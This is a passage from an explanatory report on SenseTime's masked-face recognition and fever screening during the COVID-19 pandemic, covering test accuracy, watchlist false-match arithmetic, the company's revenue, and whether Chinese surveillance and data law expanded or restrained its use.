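If the stored picture showed an uncovered face, a mask in the new picture usually reduced false matches slightly. When both pictures showed masks, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches, presumably because two people in similar masks look more alike. A threshold meant to admit one stranger in 100,000 could then admit one in 1,000. Employers who stored masked pictures of their staff would have made their gates much less secure. LG CNS avoided this by using the ID photographs it already held.

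It is unclear how closely sensetime-003 resembles the software in SenseTime's terminals. The company may have improved the algorithm considerably by February 2020. Other developers improved theirs within months. The French company Idemia reduced its false non-match rate with a medium wide mask from 65% in an October 2019 algorithm to 5.4% in a July 2020 one. SenseTime had reached about that level before the pandemic, so a version adapted to masks could have been better still, but the NIST study includes no later SenseTime algorithm.

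Performance at real gates could also be better or worse than in the test. Many of the webcam pictures were poor because border staff took them in a hurry, while an office terminal can take several pictures in good light. However, the drawn masks fitted each face and had no patterns. With a real dark mask, the camera may brighten the whole picture and overexpose the eyes, which matter most for recognition. The team did not study the effect of glasses or compare results between demographic groups.

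### Tests after 2020

Trials with real masks suggest that taking the picture can be as difficult as matching it. The US Department of Homeland Security tested cameras and algorithms on 582 volunteers in Maryland in 2020. According to Defense Daily, the best algorithms identified everyone without a mask and 96% of those with one. But the median camera failed to photograph 14% of masked people and 6% of unmasked people. Both the cameras and the algorithms seemed to have improved when the department repeated the test in 2021.

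NIST also continued its mask test. Fujitsu, which trained its software on artificial masks, ranked third in August 2021. The test was later renamed, and Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* gives a total of 263 submissions. No newer SenseTime algorithm seems to have a public mask result. The 2020 figures therefore show what one SenseTime algorithm could do just before the pandemic, but they are a poor guide to the company's software in 2026.

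### Why a door is easier than a crowd

None of these results shows that SenseTime could identify masked strangers in a station. At an office door, employees walk up to the terminal and face it, and almost all of them are on the list. Wang and colleagues contrast this with public video surveillance, where distance, angle and lighting vary, recognition is less accurate even without masks, and masks reduce accuracy further. NIST's travellers also cooperated and mostly looked at the camera.

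The size of the list matters as well. NIST tested only verification. In identification, every face on the list is another chance of a false match. As a simple approximation:

Expected false matches per search = number of faces on the list × false match rate

At a false match rate of one in 100,000, about one stranger in 100 would match somebody on a list of 1,000 employees. LG CNS said each of its terminals could store up to 50,000 faces, and a full terminal would produce an average of 0.5 false matches per stranger. A search of one million faces would produce about ten false matches for every person who walked past.

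This calculation treats the comparisons as independent and keeps the threshold fixed. In practice, an operator with a large database would raise the threshold. To return to 0.01 false matches per search of one million faces, the false match rate would have to fall to one in 100 million. Even then, a station with 10,000 passengers a day would get about 100 false matches daily. The stricter threshold would also reject more genuine matches, so the figure for an ordinary mask would rise above 5.44%.

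Identification can still work well when the list is short. A 2021 NIST study describes a pilot, begun in 2018, in which American airports photographed passengers at the boarding gate and searched for them among the people expected on that flight. With 300 passengers on the list, the same calculation gives only 0.003 false matches per search. An office gate is much closer to this case than to a citywide search.

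The consequences of an error also differ, since an employee wrongly refused at a gate can go to reception, while a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving mistaken face recognition.

Recognition in crowds therefore needs its own tests, and by 2026 some existed for other companies' products. National Physical Laboratory (2026), a study by Britain's measurement institute, examined Corsight's software, which compares live video with a police watchlist. The laboratory measured how often the software found people on the list and how often it wrongly matched people who were not, using lists of up to 180,000 faces. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, reported one incorrect alert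 in more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch disputed the force's methods, partly because its threshold came from tests of a different company's algorithm. Even if the count is right, it covers only false alerts, not people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Masks made such misses much more common in NIST's test.

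## Did the pandemic extend facial recognition surveillance?

SenseTime's cameras could flag someone with a fever in a station without identifying them, but many people in 2020 saw such systems as part of the spread of facial recognition. Quartz quoted a user of the Chinese social network Weibo who complained that technology was creeping into people's lives with the virus as an excuse. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch argued in early 2020 that the Chinese government had used earlier events, such as the 2008 Beijing Olympics, to introduce monitoring that outlasted them, and that the outbreak was becoming another such event.

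The critics' argument rests on four premises:

1. The products tied health data to people's identities.
2. The pandemic created new demand for facial recognition.
3. Emergency systems became permanent, or officials found other uses for them.
4. The law did not prevent this.

China was already buying facial recognition cameras in large numbers, so the question is whether the pandemic added to what would have happened anyway.

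### Temperatures and names

SenseTime's office products linked health data to identity, as the company's first announcement made clear. An employer with such a system can keep a history of a named person's temperature, which is more than it needs to decide whether to let that person in on a given day. One defence is that employers already know who their staff are and can ask for consent, as LG CNS did in Seoul. This defence is stronger for face recognition entry than for temperature screening, since an employee who agrees to enter by face has not necessarily agreed to a medical record.

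The public-space platform is harder to judge. SenseTime's release of 14 February mentions no database of faces, and Quartz described recognition only at building entrances. The release does say that the system "identifies" people with fever symptoms and passengers without masks, which could suggest that it determined who they were. It also says administrators can search past temperature and mask records, but SenseTime did not say what the records contained, how long operators kept them, or whether administrators could search by time, place or face.

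A record without a name can still be used to identify someone. If it includes a picture, somebody can run the picture through recognition software later. *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg's ChinaFile study of Chinese government purchases, notes that any camera can be used for facial recognition if its pictures are sharp enough. Even a time alone may be enough if it can be matched with another system's records. For example, if the platform logs 37.6°C at 8:03:15 and a fare gate 20 metres further on logs a registered travel card at 8:03:40, anyone with both logs can narrow the reading down to a few passengers.

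There is no evidence that the Beijing subway did this. Juntendo University promised to collect no image data, which would rule out the first route there, but SenseTime's release contains no such promise for the platform.

Fever checkpoints also stood in places that suit facial recognition. In July 2019, officials in Xiqiao, a township in Guangdong province, planned to buy 300 facial recognition cameras. According to ChinaFile, the "core" locations for the cameras included security checkpoints at airports and subway stations, where people line up and a camera can capture their faces one by one. A fever checkpoint could therefore be adapted for facial recognition fairly easily. But Xiqiao's officials made their plan months before the outbreak, so they did not need fever checks as a pretext.

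SenseTime's competitor Megvii faced an online backlash in February 2020, after Reuters reported that it was borrowing money to develop technology for identifying people in masks. Megvii replied that its technology was "misunderstood" and that the system on trial in Beijing located foreheads only to measure temperature. This is plausible, since measuring a forehead's temperature does not require recognising the face. However, the reply covers only that system and does not establish what the loan was for. SenseTime's office gates, by contrast, did recognise people in masks, and Hanwang said its own masked face recognition could also be used in surveillance devices.

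### Demand during the pandemic

When SenseTime applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2021, Lau (2021) wrote in the Fortune article *SenseTime’s Hong Kong IPO could be a boon* that lockdowns had increased demand for facial recognition in China and boosted the sales of SenseTime and three rivals. Caixin Global (2021) carried a Bloomberg report with similar claims.

The listing documents give a different picture. SenseTime reported the following revenue, in millions of yuan (the growth rates follow from its figures):

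| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1,853 | 3,027 | 3,446 | 63% | 14% |
| City segment | 530 | 1,271 | 1,369 | 140% | 8% |
| Business segment | 854 | 1,203 | 1,485 | 41% | 23% |
| Mainland China | 1,534 | 2,551 | 2,684 | 66% | 5% |
| Outside mainland China | 320 | 475 | 762 | 49% | 60% |

Lau also gives the 14% growth for 2020 but omits the 63% growth of the year before, which makes a slowdown look like a boom. The city segment, whose end users are mainly municipal governments, almost stopped growing. About two-thirds of the extra revenue in 2020 came from outside mainland China, most of it from Northeast Asia. Some of that may have come from fever screening in South Korea and Japan, but the accounts do not list it separately.

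SenseTime told investors that the pandemic had both hurt and helped its business. City governments diverted their budgets to fighting the virus, which delayed SenseTime's city projects. Business customers had less to invest, and some paid late. But many customers turned to automation to reduce human contact, and there was "surging demand" for contactless temperature measurement and medical image analysis.

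Later figures fit SenseTime's explanation that the pandemic slowed its growth, although the company was about to sell shares and so had a reason to blame the pandemic. In the first half of 2021, when the outbreak was largely under control in China, revenue from the city segment rose to 786 million yuan, from 231 million a year earlier. The pandemic seems to have hurt revenue again in 2022, when Shanghai and other cities had long lockdowns. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* shows total revenue falling by 19% that year, although other causes may have contributed.

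Revenue could still understate how far surveillance spread, because the number of cities using SenseTime's urban software doubled during 2020, from 47 to 94, while average revenue per city fell by almost half. But the number of cities had also more than doubled in 2019, from 21 to 47, so the growth in 2020 continued an existing trend. The software also monitors public facilities and detects incidents, so a city that used it did not necessarily use it to recognise faces.

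None of these figures shows what would have happened without the pandemic. SenseTime may have sold more fever screening systems and fewer city surveillance projects than it otherwise would have. If so, the pandemic changed what governments bought more than how much they bought.

ChinaFile's study is better suited to showing when the build-up began. Batke and Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices, in which public bodies announce what they want to buy and who won the contract. Kondi (2026) argues in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a later study of Chinese surveillance suppliers, that such records have the advantage of documenting the state's own purchasing decisions.

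According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, the number of surveillance notices rose by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019. Among the notices of awarded contracts, only one used the phrase "human face" in 2009, but about 350 did in 2018 and 470 in 2019. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* puts the spending in notices specifically for facial recognition at about 8.6 billion yuan. Much of the wider buying was part of Sharp Eyes, a national programme from 2015. Before the pandemic, the government had already set the programme's goal of covering all "key public spaces" with video by the end of 2020.

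Some police were also interested in masks for reasons unrelated to disease. Police in Luchuan County, in the Guangxi region, sought an algorithm that could detect disguises, including hats, masks, wigs and false moustaches.

The study's data stop on 19 May 2020, only a few months into the outbreak, so they cannot show whether the pandemic made purchases grow faster. Biometric Update nevertheless presented the documents as evidence that surveillance had recently intensified "amid the pandemic". ChinaFile writes that the pandemic intensified the leadership's impulse to monitor people, but this is a judgement about motives and does not come from counting notices. The notices are also incomplete, and they record what officials wanted or bought, which they did not always manage to install and connect.

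### What stayed after the emergency

In May 2020 SenseTime announced SenseMeteor, its system for paying subway fares, for two lines in Zhengzhou, four in Xi'an and, by June, all 27 stations in Harbin. Passengers who registered in a metro app could open the gate with their face or a QR code, and the system charged the fare automatically. SenseTime promoted this as a way to avoid spreading the virus through cash and tickets, so SenseMeteor looks at first like an emergency measure that became permanent. Paying by face requires identifying the passenger, as at an office gate, and links each trip to a payment account.

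Zhengzhou's metro had face-scan gates before the pandemic. *Chinese City Fully Launches Face-Scanning at Metro* (2019), a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by Khaosod English, dates them to September 2019 on Line 1 and the first section of Line 14, the same two lines SenseTime named eight months later. By early December 2019, every line in the city accepted faces, nearly 200,000 passengers had signed up, and about 10,000 a day paid by face scan. Xinhua does not name the supplier, but the overlap suggests SenseTime was promoting gates that passengers had already been using for months.

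Health was not the original reason for the Zhengzhou gates either. In December 2019, Dai wrote in *China’s subways embrace facial recognition payment systems despite rising privacy concerns* that face payment was optional and suited people with luggage or children. The pandemic seems to have given Zhengzhou a new reason to use a system it already had. The LG CNS gates in Seoul also began as a convenience and gained health checks later.

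Harbin's gates are more likely to have been installed because of the pandemic, since they were due to open in June 2020. But face payment was already spreading in other cities before the outbreak, so Harbin would probably have adopted it eventually. It is unclear whether the three cities still use SenseTime's system. If they do, the pandemic may have helped to make face payment normal, but passengers could also use a QR code, so nobody had to give the metro a picture of their face to travel.

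Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. The functions that SenseTime later added to its entrance systems in Shanghai, such as vaccination checks, were not function creep because they still served epidemic control.

The clearest Chinese example of a pandemic control being used for another purpose involved health codes rather than cameras. A health code was a coloured square on a person's phone. Green allowed the holder to travel and enter buildings, while red barred them from both and could mean quarantine. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province tried to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that their codes had turned red although they had no known contact with the virus. The city's disciplinary commission later punished five officials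 and reported that red codes had been given to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not entered the city.

As far as is known, the case did not involve SenseTime's cameras. Health codes worked through phones and registered identities, so officials did not need facial recognition to stop the depositors. But the case does show that officials used a health control against people with a grievance when it was useful to them. Any entrance system that reads health codes, including SenseTime's in Shanghai, would keep out a person with a false red code just as it would keep out someone with the virus.

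Later events give the critics less support. China dropped most health code checks in December 2022, when it abandoned its policy of stopping every outbreak, so its most far-reaching digital control of the pandemic did not become a permanent condition of entering shops and trains. Facial recognition has also continued to spread for reasons other than the pandemic. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that Hong Kong police added it to the city's camera network in November 2026 to track criminal suspects, citing crime and security.

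### What the law allowed

China had no law devoted to facial recognition when the pandemic began. But on 4 February 2020, two days before SenseTime's first announcement, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, banned the use of personal information collected for epidemic control for any other purpose. Two years later, officials in Zhengzhou used such information for another purpose despite the ban.

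Chinese legal scholars had been asking for stronger limits since before the outbreak. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a 2019 plan to sort Beijing subway passengers by facial recognition at security checks, and in 2020 she opposed a face recognition entry system at her own housing compound. In a 2019 online survey that ChinaFile describes, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made places such as public transport and campuses safer, while 80% worried about poor data security. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the population.

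The Supreme People's Court gave people a clearer basis for lawsuits with a judicial interpretation in force from 1 August 2021. Under it, a hotel, shopping centre, station or airport that breaks the law by using facial recognition on visitors infringes their rights. Residents can also demand another way into their building if the property manager allows entry only by facial recognition, which was close to Lao's complaint. But an organisation is not liable if it needed to process facial data to respond to a public health emergency. The interpretation also does not apply to facial data processed before August 2021, so it came too late for most of the 2020 installations.

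The Personal Information Protection Law then took effect on 1 November 2021. It treats biometric and health data as sensitive, so an organisation may process them only for a specific purpose, only when it is sufficiently necessary, and only with strict protective measures. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security, and the operator must put up clear signs. SenseTime acknowledged in its listing documents that it was subject to "complex and evolving" rules on privacy and data, Lau reports.

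Article 13 of the law also lets an organisation process personal information without consent if this is necessary to respond to a public health emergency. Such exceptions are common, and the European Union's data protection regulation has a comparable one. The organisation still has other duties, such as deleting the data once it has served its purpose. A station could therefore screen passengers for fever without their consent, but it would have more trouble justifying a searchable archive of their temperatures after the emergency.

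The most specific rules took effect after the pandemic, on 1 June 2025. Issued by the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, they bar organisations from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone when another method would work equally well. Face data should normally stay on the device that collects it, and an organisation that stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. That would include a metro operator with as many registered users as Zhengzhou had in 2019, if it stored all their faces, but not an office with 1,000 employees. The 2021 law's emergency exception still applies because the law outranks these measures.

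It is unclear how strictly regulators have enforced the 2025 measures, particularly against public bodies. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an American campaign group, told ChinaFile that other governments have the same incentives to monitor people, but that in China there is "no countervailing price to doing so openly". The Zhengzhou officials were punished, but through the Communist Party's disciplinary system after a public outcry, rather than under the Personal Information Protection Law, which had already been in force for seven months.
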